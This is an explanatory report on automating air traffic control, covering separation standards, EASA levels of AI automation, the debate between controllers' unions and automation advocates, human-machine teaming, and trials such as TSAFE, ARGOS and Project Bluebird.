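# Automation alongside air traffic controllers and pilots: why teaming fails and what trials show

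## How aircraft are kept apart and where automation already takes part

Air traffic control directs aircraft on the ground and through controlled airspace. Its main purpose is to prevent collisions, though it also keeps traffic moving and gives pilots information about weather and other hazards. The first control tower opened in 1920 at Croydon, near London, and in the 1950s radar began to let controllers follow aircraft they could not see. Controllers today watch digital displays, talk to pilots by radio and, in some towers, still track movements on paper. Software supports most of this work, but how much it decides varies by task.

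### One flight, several controllers

A series of controllers handles an airliner between one airport and the next. A ground controller directs it along the taxiways, and a tower controller clears it to take off. A terminal controller then guides its climb through the crowded airspace around the airport. Area controllers handle the cruise from a large centre that may be far from any point on the route. The order reverses as the aircraft descends, lands and taxis to its gate.

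Each centre divides its airspace into sectors, and one controller or a small team is responsible for keeping aircraft apart in each sector. Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Air Traffic Controllers?* says sectors range from a few cubic miles at the busiest airports to more than 30,000 cubic miles at high altitude.

Controllers direct traffic by issuing clearances, which are instructions or permissions for pilots to do things such as change heading or level. The pilot must follow a clearance, and repeats it over the radio so that the controller can catch a mishearing. But the captain has final authority over the safety of the aircraft, and in an emergency may depart from a clearance as far as safety requires.

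Before an aircraft reaches the edge of a sector, the controllers on either side agree how it will cross. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes how NATS, the main British air traffic control provider, teaches this to new trainees. The agreement fixes a point of transfer and a level, and every aircraft needs one agreement to enter the sector and another to leave it. The first controller must deliver the aircraft as agreed, and then tells the crew which radio frequency to call next. If the agreed level proves impossible, the controller must renegotiate with the neighbouring controller in good time.

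These agreements limit how a controller can solve any single problem. A turn or descent that resolves a conflict in one sector may bring the aircraft to the boundary at the wrong level and create a conflict for the next controller. An automated system that took over the work would have to follow the same agreements.

### Separation, and making sure of it

Separation is the minimum distance that controllers must keep between aircraft. In the NATS course it is 5 nautical miles sideways or 1,000 feet vertically, though smaller distances apply closer to airports. Controllers need to meet only one of these minimums, so one aircraft may fly directly above another if they are at least 1,000 feet apart, and two aircraft may fly at the same level if they are at least 5 nautical miles apart. Controllers lose separation only when two aircraft are closer than both minimums at the same time.

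Trainees learn to meet the minima, and Carvell and colleagues explain that controllers must also *ensure* separation by giving instructions that keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows.

Suppose two airliners are flying straight at each other, 60 nautical miles apart, each at 450 knots (nautical miles per hour). The gap closes by 15 nautical miles a minute, so they will be 5 miles apart in 3 minutes 40 seconds and meet 20 seconds later. One is level at 34,000 feet. The other is at 30,000 feet, and its crew wants to climb to 36,000.

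The controller could clear the lower aircraft straight to 36,000 feet. If it climbs at 2,000 feet a minute, it will pass 35,000 feet, 1,000 feet above the other aircraft's level, after two and a half minutes. The two will still be 22.5 miles apart, so there is no conflict. But if the crew start the climb a minute late and the aircraft, heavy with fuel, manages only 1,500 feet a minute, it will reach the other aircraft's level when the two are 5 miles apart, and they will pass with 500 feet between them. Only a further radio call could prevent this, and the frequency may be busy or the radio may have failed.

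The safer method is to clear the aircraft to 33,000 feet first. If the controller says nothing more, it levels off there and passes 1,000 feet beneath the other aircraft, even if it climbs slowly or starts late. Once the two have passed, the controller clears it to 36,000 feet. This method interrupts the climb and adds a radio call. Alternatively, the controller can turn one aircraft to pass behind the other, which allows an uninterrupted climb.

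This standard is harder for software to meet than it may look. A program that predicts the most likely path of each aircraft could approve the direct climb and be right on most days, but ensured separation requires a plan that stays safe when winds, pilots or engines don't behave as predicted. A record without any loss of separation is therefore weaker evidence of good control than it seems, because some of the plans behind it may have depended on a later call getting through.

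### What software does in each layer

Three layers protect aircraft from collision, each on a different timescale. Traffic flow management plans routes and departure times hours or days ahead to avoid overloading sectors and airports. Controllers are responsible for separation and look minutes ahead. Onboard collision avoidance equipment acts in the last moments, when the other two layers have failed.

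In the first layer, software already combines weather, schedules and expected demand to forecast where traffic will exceed capacity, and recommends different routes or times. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began using one such tool, SMART, around Washington in September 2026. Staff are supposed to review each suggestion before it takes effect, according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*. People easily confuse this layer with the others. KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026) reported that a local congressman objected to "an unproven AI air traffic control system", while the head of the company that built SMART insisted that it does not automate air traffic control. The company is right on that narrow point, because traffic managers use the tool and controllers still separate the aircraft.

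In the second layer, software projects each aircraft's path and flags pairs that may come too close, and the controller decides what to do about them. Carvell and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no system in use anywhere automates controllers' decisions, after more than five decades of research, and that existing tools do not suggest actions either. The *ARGOS Factsheet* from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, describes the same limit in the aids available to controllers at EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre, which handles the upper airspace over the Benelux countries and north-western Germany. EUROCONTROL intends ARGOS, the planned replacement, to show controllers conflict-free options as well. Carvell and colleagues consider ARGOS the closest any project has come to automating decisions, but it was not in operation when they wrote, and it relies on heuristics, or rules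 of thumb, rather than recent machine learning.

Later evidence is consistent with this. In a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026), the regulator for most of Europe, listed assistance to air traffic controllers among the applications still being explored. It described more advanced automation as a longer-term prospect.

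The improvements in this layer have mostly been to the information controllers receive. According to CANSO, a trade body for air navigation providers, controllers at Maastricht can use a data link to set up "electronic contracts" with individual aircraft, which then report details such as their route and altitude without anyone speaking on the radio. Researchers are also training models to predict how fast an aircraft will climb or descend, the quantity that was wrong in the head-on example. At Heathrow, NATS has tested a system called Aimee, which monitors the airfield through panoramic cameras and alerts controllers to possible conflicts. These tools give controllers earlier or better warnings, but controllers still choose which clearances to give.

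The third layer is different. Airliners carry a device called TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously near. The command is a resolution advisory, and it comes from equipment on the aircraft and not from a controller. So software in daily service does choose manoeuvres that keep aircraft from hitting each other, but only in an emergency, and on most aircraft a pilot then flies them. (Traffic services for drones, which check planned routes against one another before take-off, are newer and stand largely apart from this arrangement.)

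"AI is entering air traffic control" can therefore mean several different things. A mistaken flow plan may cause delay or overload a sector, but controllers have hours to notice it. A mistaken clearance can put two aircraft on converging paths within minutes. A mistaken resolution advisory leaves almost no time for anyone to correct it.

### Levels of automation

The layers describe when software acts, but systems also differ in how much of a task they take over. In 2000 the human factors researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed that automation can apply to four functions, which correspond to stages in human thinking: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. EASA adopts their model in its 2024 guidance on machine learning. For the two airliners above, radar gathers their positions, a conflict detector analyses where they are going, somebody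 decides on 33,000 feet, and somebody sends the clearance. A system can be highly automated in the first two functions and not at all in the others, as is broadly true of most control centres today.

EASA uses these functions to define three levels of AI, each with two parts. The levels differ mainly in how much authority the human user keeps.

| EASA level | What the system does | User's authority | Example from EASA |
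|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps to gather or analyse information | Full | A prediction on the user's display |
| 1B | Helps the user to decide | Full | A suggested radio frequency, which the pilot accepts or amends |
| 2A | Acts automatically, under the user's direction | Full | An automatic landing that the pilot can break off |
| 2B | Takes some decisions itself and shares tasks with the user | Partial | A virtual co-pilot in an aircraft with a reduced crew |
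| 3A | Decides and acts; the user can override it for safety after an alert | Limited | A fleet of drones under one operator, who can end a flight |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no user involved | None | |

A conflict detector built with machine learning would be level 1A. It would be 1B if it offered the controller a choice of safe flight levels, and 2A if it also transmitted the chosen clearance by itself. The human user remains accountable at levels 1 and 2, but EASA treats accountability at level 3 as a question that still needs work. Draft guidance for level 3 appeared only in June 2026, when EASA (2026) opened a consultation on operations in which the human user is remote or absent. The agency's September paper added a level 0 for systems that process information with no direct user and no link to a decision.

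EASA's scheme covers only systems that contain a machine-learning model, so a conventional program has no EASA level no matter how much authority it has. A system's level depends on the most it can do, even if its users normally ask for less.

An older scale, in the US National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), divides decision-making more finely, into ten steps. At step 1 the computer offers no help, and at steps 2 to 4 it offers all the options, then a few, then only one. At step 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at step 6 it goes ahead unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. At step 7 it acts and then informs the human, and by step 10 it ignores the human. The council argued that riskier and less certain tasks should stay lower on the scale. When a computer hands an aircraft from one controller to another, the result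 is easy to predict, but when it sends a clearance to a cockpit, the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow it wrongly.

### In the loop and on the loop

Steps 5 and 6 differ in whether a human is *in the loop* or *on the loop*, a distinction that recurs throughout the debate. A human in the loop must approve each action before it takes effect. A human on the loop monitors the machine as it acts and can step in. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) describes a prototype that puts the human on the loop, a digital assistant for controllers who run an airport tower remotely. The assistant carries out repetitive tasks and can take certain actions unless the controller vetoes them.

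Having a controller in the loop differs most from having one on the loop when the controller does nothing. If a controller in the loop is distracted, no new clearance goes out, and the aircraft stay safe and only lose time, provided the earlier clearances ensured separation. If a controller on the loop is distracted, the machine's action goes ahead, whether it is good or bad. EASA's levels do not match this distinction exactly. Level 2A includes systems that carry out a human's decision as well as systems that make their own decisions, which the human can overrule. A description of a system as "level 2" therefore still needs to explain what happens when the user does not respond.

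Requiring a person's approval also doesn't guarantee that they will consider the decision carefully. EASA warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and advises authorities to ask whether the role expected of the human is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions. A controller on the loop may have very little time to intervene. If the controller had 20 seconds to notice a clearance for the two airliners above, see what was wrong and veto it, the aircraft would close another 5 nautical miles in that time, which is the entire sideways minimum.

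## Three views of who should decide

A controller who has 20 seconds to veto a machine's clearance has little chance to use that authority. People who work on air traffic automation disagree about whether to build such systems. Controllers' and pilots' organisations want people to make the decisions, with advice from machines. Some engineers and research programmes want machines to handle routine traffic while people supervise. Other researchers, mostly in human factors, think both arrangements will fail unless designers treat the people and the machine as one team from the start. They all disagree most about separation, since software already forecasts traffic flow and pilots already act on resolution advisories.

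### Controllers and pilots decide

The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA) represents air traffic controllers (ATCOs) worldwide. Its policy, reproduced in IFATCA's *ATCO skills with the use of Artificial Intelligence and legal liability* (2025), is that AI should support controllers' decisions and never replace them. IFATCA's *Review of Automation Policies* (2024) traces the basis of the federation's automation policy to 1991, and that policy still calls the controller "the key element" of the system.

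In December 2025, the European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) took a similar position in their joint paper, *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*. They want an AI system to offer the pilot options, never a single outcome, and to show how it selected them and a confidence level for each. The pilot would choose an option, or none, and start any action. TCAS, the collision avoidance system on airliners, already gives pilots a single command, so requiring options would be stricter than current practice for conventional software.

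The US government also says it will keep controllers. Asked whether AI would manage the airspace in place of a controller, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said "hell no" (CBS News, *Transportation Secretary Duffy on concerns of AI replacing air traffic controllers*). The controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA), has been more guarded about particular tools. It told Texas Public Radio that it had no part in designing or testing SMART, the FAA's new planning software (*Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*, 2026).

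Unions and professional bodies have an interest in protecting their members' jobs, and IFATCA lists possible job losses among the effects of automation. They also make five safety arguments, which can still be right despite that interest.

Much of the case rests on events that nobody foresaw. ECA and IFALPA warn that an AI system may stop responding, or invent an answer without making this clear to the user, at the edge of its operational design domain (the conditions in which engineers specify that it should work). An experienced pilot can improvise. IFATCA similarly argues that designers cannot anticipate every situation, so people have to complete the design as they work. Eadicicco (2025), in *America is grappling with an air traffic controller shortage. Can AI help?*, quotes Ross Sagun, a former pilot and controller, who listens for stress in a pilot's or colleague's voice as a sign that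 something is wrong. Engineers could train software to detect vocal stress now that someone has named it as a signal, so the argument is stronger for signals that nobody has thought to list.

People also provide a check on the machine, and the check is valuable because people and software tend to fail in different ways. According to the National Academies' *Machine and Network Elements of Team Decision Making*, automated systems have tended to break down suddenly when overloaded, often without warning, while human performance declines gradually. (The same chapter adds that systems based on statistics and learning are often less brittle than those based on fixed rules.)

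The value of the human check depends on whether the controller and the software make mistakes independently. Suppose the software overlooks one conflict in 10,000 and the controller overlooks one in 1,000. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss one conflict in 10 million. But if the controller has come to rely on the software and overlooks half of the conflicts it fails to flag, both will miss one in 20,000, which is only half the risk of using the software alone.

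Pilots apply the same reasoning to the size of the crew. *The Fight to Keep Two Pilots on the Flight Deck* (2025), from the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) in North America, argues that removing one pilot removes a layer of safety. ICAO (2025), the United Nations aviation agency, circulated an information paper for its assembly that puts the burden of proof on those who would remove a pilot. It says nobody has shown that algorithms which respond in place of a pilot are safer than two well-trained, well-rested pilots. The paper fairly describes a gap in the evidence, but the gap doesn't show that the algorithms are less safe.

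The third argument is that everyone involved in an emergency needs to know who has final authority. The European Cockpit Association's *Safeguarding Pilot Authority as a Cornerstone of Air Transport Safety* points out that international, European and American rules all protect the captain's final authority. It adds that a captain with independent authority can resist an airline's commercial pressure, while a system the airline configures might not. If a machine could also issue clearances in a controller's sector, pilots and neighbouring controllers would have to know which instruction prevailed. IFATCA's *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machine System Group (JCHMS)* (2025) therefore asks everyone involved in a new system to discuss, during design, whether the AI or the controller is in control.

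Someone also has to take over when equipment fails. In November 2026 an outage led the FAA to order a nationwide ground stop. In KCLU's *Air traffic controllers' union head on the nationwide ground stop* (2026), NATCA's president, Nick Daniels, said that when a radio frequency starts to cut out, controllers look for a nearby colleague whose frequency still reaches the aircraft and move the aircraft to it. Every flight landed, and Daniels credited the controllers with keeping the system safe.

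The outage is good evidence that people can keep traffic safe with damaged tools. But the ground stop kept new flights on the ground, and the controllers were already directing the aircraft when the equipment failed. A controller who had only been watching a machine direct them would have known less about the traffic. To guard against this, IFATCA's policy requires that controllers always be able to manage their airspace safely without the tools, and the federation's 2024 review proposed that they practise for automation failure at least once a year. If skills fade anyway, IFATCA wants air traffic providers to reduce traffic during a system failure to what controllers can still handle.

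The last argument is that someone must answer for the result. ECA and IFALPA argue that as long as pilots and controllers are accountable for outcomes, they need matching control. IFATCA likewise holds that controllers' responsibility should shrink as automation grows and they become less able to intervene. This is partly about fairness, but it also affects safety, because people who expect to be blamed may decide differently.

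In an example from IFATCA, a controller rejects a machine's advice, sure that it is wrong, and two aircraft then lose separation. The federation expects that the controller would be held liable in practice. If the controller had followed the advice with the same result, IFATCA's policy is that the controller should not be liable, although courts would decide. Under those rules, controllers protect themselves best by accepting advice they distrust. Leaving the decision to the controller does not remove this problem, because it arises even when the machine only advises.

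These arguments reflect a doubt about what machines can do. IFATCA's *The future of Air Traffic Management* accepts that AI is improving fast in work such as weather measurement and maintenance, but suggests that it may lag in keeping aircraft separated. The federation's specialists repeated the point in April 2026 in IFATCA's *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machines System working group (JCHMS WG)*. They saw promise in better prediction and in processing speech and images, but thought that researchers might be too ambitious about controllers' core tasks.

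### The machine handles routine traffic

SESAR, the European Union's programme for modernising air traffic management, is more confident. In the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Automation roadmap*, machines exchange routine messages directly with each other, voice is no longer the main way of communicating, and people concentrate on situations too complex for automation. The programme expects that simple tasks can reach high levels of automation without AI, and that harder tasks will need it. EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre is taking a smaller step in this direction with ARGOS. The NASA engineer Heinz Erzberger argued in the early 2000s for a larger one, in which ground computers would send conflict-free routes straight to aircraft.

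Their case begins with demand. NATCA's *We Guide You Home* (2026) puts US traffic at more than 16 million flights a year, or about 44,000 a day, and reports a record day of more than 57,000, about 30 per cent above the average. *AI-Driven Automation and Flexibility for Air Traffic Control*, from Germany's aerospace research centre (DLR), describes European control as near its limits because of rising traffic, staff shortages, climate-related constraints and growing complexity. It proposes a "digital controller" that would act as a partner and let one person run a sector alone.

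The United States has a severe shortage of controllers. Daniels told KCLU that the country has about 11,000 certified controllers and needs about 14,000, and that most work ten-hour days, six days a week. The FAA's leadership and the union disagree about how many are needed. The FAA's *Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026-2028* reports that a hiring surge and financial incentives produced a net gain of 568 controllers, many of them still in training. That is less than a fifth of the gap the union describes.

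A shortage of controllers supports automating aircraft separation only if recruitment and better planning cannot close the gap. The FAA plans to address the shortage with more hiring, better schedules, and simulators that can cut training time for new controllers by up to 27 per cent. It plans to use AI to simulate and manage traffic before the day of departure, which is traffic flow management rather than separation.

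Even with enough recruits, adding controllers helps only up to a point. The usual response to heavy traffic is to split a sector in two and give each half to a different controller. This divides the work of watching for conflicts, but it also adds a boundary, and every flight that crosses it needs a handover.

Some invented figures show the effect. Suppose each flight costs a controller half a minute of handover work, and watching it and resolving its conflicts along a stretch of route takes another minute and a half. A single controller with 20 flights an hour is then busy for 40 minutes of the hour. Now divide the stretch into *n* sectors, one after another, and share the watching equally. With *q* flights an hour, each controller is busy for

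*q* × (0.5 + 1.5/*n*) minutes.

If controllers should be busy for at most 50 minutes an hour, 40 flights need two sectors and 80 flights need twelve. At 100 flights, handovers alone take up the 50 minutes, so adding sectors can't keep controllers within the limit. Splitting airspace side by side or by height may avoid some handovers, but flights that turn, climb or descend still cross the new boundaries.

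By the same calculation, if an electronic link halved the handover work, 80 flights would need only four sectors, and people could still make every decision about separation. Part of the capacity argument therefore supports automating the routine exchange of information, which controllers' organisations also favour. The stronger claim, that machines must choose clearances too, applies to traffic beyond what this and similar improvements could handle.

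Human error is another reason to consider automation. Controllers mishear, forget and tire, and six-day weeks probably make this worse. CBS News noted a series of apparent controller mistakes, including one in a fatal collision at LaGuardia Airport in New York in March 2026. Duffy acknowledged that people make mistakes and concluded that they need better tools. Someone who favours supervised automation would give the task to the machine for the same reason. Choosing between these views requires knowing how many errors the machine would prevent and how many new ones it would introduce.

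Advocates of automation also point out that a machine can take into account a flight's whole path, while a controller mostly solves problems inside one sector. A program that covered many sectors could act sooner and with smaller turns. To move 5 nautical miles to the side of its original path, an aircraft must turn by about 3 degrees if it has 100 miles in which to do so, and by about 11 degrees if it has only 25. However, forecasts of wind and climb become less reliable further ahead, so some early turns will prove unnecessary.

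If automation is used to handle more traffic, controllers may be unable to take over when it fails. Suppose a controller can safely handle 15 aircraft without help, and automation allows 30 in the same sector. If the automation fails, the controller faces 30. IFATCA lists traffic too heavy for people to manage during a failure among the main dangers of automation. A provider could keep traffic at 15, but would then gain little capacity. To allow more, it needs a backup that does not depend on the controller, such as a second, independent machine or a way to thin out the traffic before aircraft come too close. Advocates of supervision therefore have to show that the backup works as well as the main system.

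### People and machine as one team

Both camps treat the problem as how to divide up tasks. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, asked instead what people do when they work well together, and what a machine would have to do to take part. They started from a "Basic Compact", an often unspoken agreement to coordinate, put shared goals ahead of one's own short-term ones, and repair misunderstandings. Anyone who intends to drop out must tell the others. Controllers on either side of a sector boundary have such a compact when they agree how aircraft will cross it.

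The compact depends on three further conditions, which are easiest to see in the example of the two airliners flying towards each other, one level at 34,000 feet and the other climbing from 30,000 to 36,000. Suppose a program now proposes clearances and the controller works alongside it.

*Mutual predictability* means that each partner can tell roughly what the other will do. If the program always levels the climbing aircraft off at 33,000 feet until the two aircraft have passed, the controller can plan other traffic around that. If a small change in the wind sometimes makes the program turn the aircraft instead, the controller can no longer safely send a third aircraft through the space beside them. The program must also predict the controller, who may be about to use 33,000 feet for another aircraft. Klein and colleagues noted that a machine that adapts more to its user may become harder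 for the user to predict.

*Directability* means that each partner can change what the other is doing as priorities change. A controller who can only accept or reject a proposal has very little of it. A more useful option would be to tell the program to keep the aircraft below 33,000 feet for the next ten minutes and let it plan again within that limit. Klein and colleagues described such rules as a way for people to set bounds on a machine they do not fully trust. People can change these rules during operation without rewriting the software.

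*Common ground* is the knowledge and assumptions that partners share, and know that they share. For example, a pilot might radio a report of severe turbulence at 33,000 feet. The controller hears it, but the program has no access to the radio and keeps proposing that level. The controller may then think the program has assessed the turbulence as acceptable. The plan is bad even though both the controller and the program responded reasonably to the information they had. Klein and colleagues saw people work to prevent this kind of misunderstanding during an Army exercise. When an important event appeared on a large shared display, the brigade commander telephoned a staff member to make sure they had noticed it, because the display could not show him whether they had.

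Their other challenges follow from these conditions. The control-room examples below are illustrations.

| Challenge | What the machine must do | Example in a control room |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate models | Judge what the other partners intend and whether they are in difficulty | Notice that a controller is falling behind with radio calls |
| Revealing status and intentions | Make clear what it is doing and will do next | Show that it plans to turn an aircraft in two minutes |
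| Interpreting signals | Understand the signals that people give | Treat a long pause as possible doubt instead of consent |
| Goal negotiation | Revise its goals with others when the situation changes | Put an aircraft that is short of fuel ahead of reducing delay |
| Collaboration | Treat every plan as provisional | Keep the parts of a plan that the controller likes and rework the rest |
| Attention management | Direct attention to what matters without flooding people with messages | Show one serious conflict above ten minor alerts |
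| Cost control | Keep the effort of coordination low | Avoid asking for approval of every routine handover |

Klein and colleagues take one of their clearest examples of failure from aviation. When ice on a wing makes the lift uneven, an automatic system can compensate without alerting the crew. The pilots may learn of the trouble only when the system is close to its limit, and then have to take over an aircraft that is already hard to control. The usual remedy is an alarm at a fixed threshold, but it tends to sound either too early, so people learn to discount it, or too late to help.

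This view implies a criticism of each of the other two. If a machine gives advice but cannot explain its advice or take direction, the controller must either work out every answer again, which saves no time, or accept it on trust, which removes the independent check. If a machine handles routine work and leaves people whatever is too complex, they get the hardest cases with the least recent practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge included this danger among the "ironies of automation" in 1983. IFATCA calls this division of work "left over" design and rejects it, although it closely resembles the one in SESAR's roadmap.

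IFATCA thus belongs to two camps. It wants controllers to keep the final decision and regulators to certify people and tools as one system, including how that system behaves when a tool fails or misleads. EASA's guidance on teamwork goes further than most unions would. As IFATCA summarises it, a system should be able to ask the user to cross-check its decisions, respond when the user rejects a proposal, and detect the user's poor decisions when time is short. Pham, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *Human-AI Hybrid Paradigm for Collaborative Air Traffic Management Systems*, also favour a partnership, because air traffic management tolerates so few errors.

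Almost everyone in the debate, including SESAR, speaks of "teaming", so the word alone does little to settle who should decide. Even good teamwork doesn't determine who decides when the partners disagree and have only seconds left. In 2004, Klein and colleagues themselves doubted that machines could become full partners. They thought no existing or foreseeable automation could enter into the compact as people do, and that future systems might at best resemble a novice or a young child, literal-minded and poor at anticipating others. Today's language models can discuss a plan in ordinary speech, which removes one of the obstacles they described. It remains to be shown that these models are also predictable, or that they will recognise when they are reaching their limits.

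### Where the views differ on the facts

Values account for part of the disagreement, such as how much weight to give to a person's accountability. Much of the rest turns on questions that trials and accident records can help to answer:

1. Can a machine control a sector safely? Supervised automation depends on it, and controllers' organisations doubt it.
2. Do people notice when automation fails, and recover in time? Supervisors must be able to, and so must controllers whose tools have stopped working.
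3. Do controllers accept good advice and reject bad advice? If they tend to accept everything, a rule that the machine only advises offers less protection than it appears to.
4. What happens when a machine and a controller give pilots opposite instructions? The answer tests the claim that authority should rest with one identifiable person.
5. Can one person direct many uncrewed vehicles, or work well with a machine that drafts plans? Armed forces have tried both.
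6. Can automated services keep drones and piloted aircraft apart in the same airspace, where a controller may not be speaking to all of them?
7. Do tools work better when controllers and pilots help to design and test them? IFATCA and the advocates of team design both assume so.

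## Can a machine control a sector safely?

No air traffic provider lets a machine separate airliners by itself, so there is no safety record to judge by. The evidence comes from engineers' designs, replays of past traffic and simulator exams. In a British exam based on the course for trainee controllers, one program failed on safety even though it kept every aircraft apart.

### A planner with a simpler backup

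In *Transforming the NAS*, Heinz Erzberger put the number of aircraft that one controller can safely monitor at about 15. A preliminary study had suggested that the airspace could hold several times as much traffic if separation minimums were the only constraint. Erzberger therefore proposed the Advanced Airspace Concept, in which ground computers would take over separation and send new paths straight to aircraft by data link.

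The main program keeps a planned path for every aircraft. Typically each time the radar updates, it searches for pairs that will lose separation within about 20 minutes. When it finds a pair, it works out a new path that resolves the conflict without causing another and then returns the aircraft to its route. Once the pilot receives the new path and replies that the crew will comply, the program records the change. The exchange should normally take less than two minutes.

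Controllers would look after aircraft whose data link had failed, plan around bad weather and deal with unusual events. But they could not change a path without the program's approval, which reverses the usual human-in-the-loop arrangement. The program would have to approve every change because one unrecorded turn would make its other predictions unreliable.

Erzberger expected the planner to need more than a million lines of code, which is too many to verify rigorously. The design therefore includes a backup called TSAFE, which has about 20,000 lines, runs on separate computers and shares no software with the planner. TSAFE looks only three or four minutes ahead. It has few remedies, mainly a new level or heading, and does not try to return the aircraft to its route. While the planner is still working, TSAFE waits until one or two minutes before the predicted loss of separation, in case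 the planner finds a better answer. TSAFE's instruction then keeps the aircraft clear of others for about four minutes, during which the planner can try again. If both programs fail, aircraft still have TCAS.

TSAFE also allows for pilots who do something unexpected. It predicts two paths for each aircraft, one that continues its present motion and one that follows its plan. This gives four combinations for each pair of aircraft, and TSAFE reports a conflict if it finds one in any of them. This method produces more false alerts, which Erzberger considered acceptable over so short a period.

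Suppose the planner clears the lower of the two head-on airliners straight to 36,000 feet, and its crew start a minute late and climb slowly. Once the radar shows the slow climb, TSAFE can project it forward and find the conflict about two and a half minutes before the aircraft lose separation, which is enough time to send a correction.

However, the original clearance did not ensure separation, because it was safe only if a second message got through. Erzberger's design relies instead on constant checking and quick correction, and it is debatable whether a machine needs to meet the standard NATS teaches its trainees. A computer doesn't get distracted and can recheck every aircraft several times a minute. But a failed computer or data link could affect every aircraft in the sector at once, and then it would matter a great deal whether the last clearances were safe without a follow-up.

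Russell Paielli, another NASA engineer, tested TSAFE on radar recordings of 100 incidents in which controllers' errors had led to a loss of separation. His paper *Tactical Conflict Resolution using Vertical Maneuvers in Enroute Airspace* reports that TSAFE resolved 84 of them in simulation, using only changes of level. The program resolved 94 after Paielli added level changes that controllers had failed to enter in the computer and corrected entries that did not match what the pilots had understood. The ten extra cases show how much such a program depends on knowing what controllers have told the pilots.

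In one incident, a Boeing 757 was at 35,000 feet and a regional jet was approaching almost head-on at 36,000. A controller cleared the jet to descend through the Boeing's level. The aircraft lost separation 39 seconds later and came within 2 nautical miles and 300 feet of each other. In the replay, TSAFE detected the conflict as soon as the controller typed in the new level, and rejected the entry. But the controller had given the clearance by radio a few seconds earlier, so the check would have prevented the error only if the controller had typed in the level before speaking.

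These were difficult cases that human controllers had got wrong, so 84 out of 100 is a good result. But the sample is weak evidence about ordinary traffic because it leaves out every conflict that controllers resolved correctly, and TSAFE might have handled some of those badly. The simulated pilots also responded after a fixed 10-second delay, while Erzberger noted that real crews may start a climb several minutes after receiving the clearance.

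Erzberger estimated that a mature system would double or triple capacity and cut controllers' errors by 90 per cent. The 90 per cent figure came from an analysis of how faults could combine, and no trial has tested it. Erzberger wrote a few years later, in *Automated Conflict Resolution for Air Traffic Control*, that controllers had used automatic conflict detection for more than 20 years, but that automatic resolution was not yet mature enough for them to use.

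### ARGOS starts with the easy traffic

Erzberger proposed introducing automation in stages, for example by first giving computers all the airspace above 37,000 feet. EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre also plans to automate only part of the job at first, but it divides the work by difficulty instead of altitude. Its planned system, ARGOS, would separate aircraft automatically in basic situations and help controllers in complex ones.

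Hendrickx, in *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC*, explains this choice by comparing two routes to full automation. If the centre automates more and more tasks across all traffic, it must eventually pass through a stage where the machine makes most decisions and people only monitor it. The centre can avoid this stage if it fully automates a small part of the traffic first and then expands that part. Maastricht chose the second route, in which controllers would keep working on complex traffic instead of monitoring a machine.

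Somebody still has to decide which flights are basic. In *Flight-Based Control Allocation* (de Rooij, Tisza and Borst, 2024), six controllers divided simulated traffic between themselves and an automated system in 90-minute sessions. All six said that people should handle complex climbs and descents. Among flights that entered and left the airspace at the same level, 70 per cent were under automation for at least 95 per cent of their time there, compared with 50 per cent of flights that had to change level, which are harder to predict. A flight can also stop being basic partway through, for example if the crew ask to avoid a storm, so it must be possible to reassign flights while they are in the air.

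According to Hendrickx, ARGOS must send the flights it controls directly to their exit points, let them climb as early and descend as late as possible, and avoid repeatedly changing its plans. It must also leave more space between aircraft the further ahead it predicts, with 5 nautical miles now, 6 in one minute and 8 in eight minutes.

The additional 3 miles would absorb an error of about 22 knots in how fast two aircraft approach each other, if the error lasted the full eight minutes. That is useful protection against a poor wind forecast but not much against a late climb, because the two head-on airliners cover 3 miles in 12 seconds. A system with these margins would also need to allow for uncertainty in the climb. Maastricht planned to use machine learning to predict climb rates and speeds from details such as the aircraft type, the airline and the temperature.

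ARGOS would also check that crews had understood its instructions by comparing each new level it sent by data link with the level the crew selected in the cockpit. This could catch some misunderstandings before the aircraft began to climb or descend.

EUROCONTROL expects ARGOS to carry out its own solutions only under certain conditions, such as at night. It is still developing the system, and its *Provision of time-based support for the Human Machine Interface (HMI) Programmer services* (2026) invited bids by 22 June 2026 to supply a programmer for the ARGOS interface. The plans would introduce automation cautiously, but they cannot show how well ARGOS controls traffic.

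### Two programs take the trainee course

Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, develops AI agents that choose clearances and issue them to simulated aircraft, and has tested how well they control traffic. The agents work in a digital twin, a computer model of British airspace that draws on real data. According to *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026), the twin combines radar records, flight plans, sector boundaries, coordination procedures and weather with a machine-learning model of how aircraft perform. That performance model is probabilistic, so it can give a range of climb rates for an aircraft instead of a single figure.

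In *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) place these agents between EASA's levels 2 and 3, because the agents select and carry out actions while a human may be able to override them. The agents have far more authority than any tool controllers use today, but only in simulation.

To test the agents, Carvell and colleagues adapted the first practical course that NATS gives its trainees. The human course lasts five months and includes about 30 simulator exercises in an imaginary sector called Medway. The researchers held 15 workshops with controllers and instructors to decide which parts a program could take, and named the adapted course Machine Basic Training.

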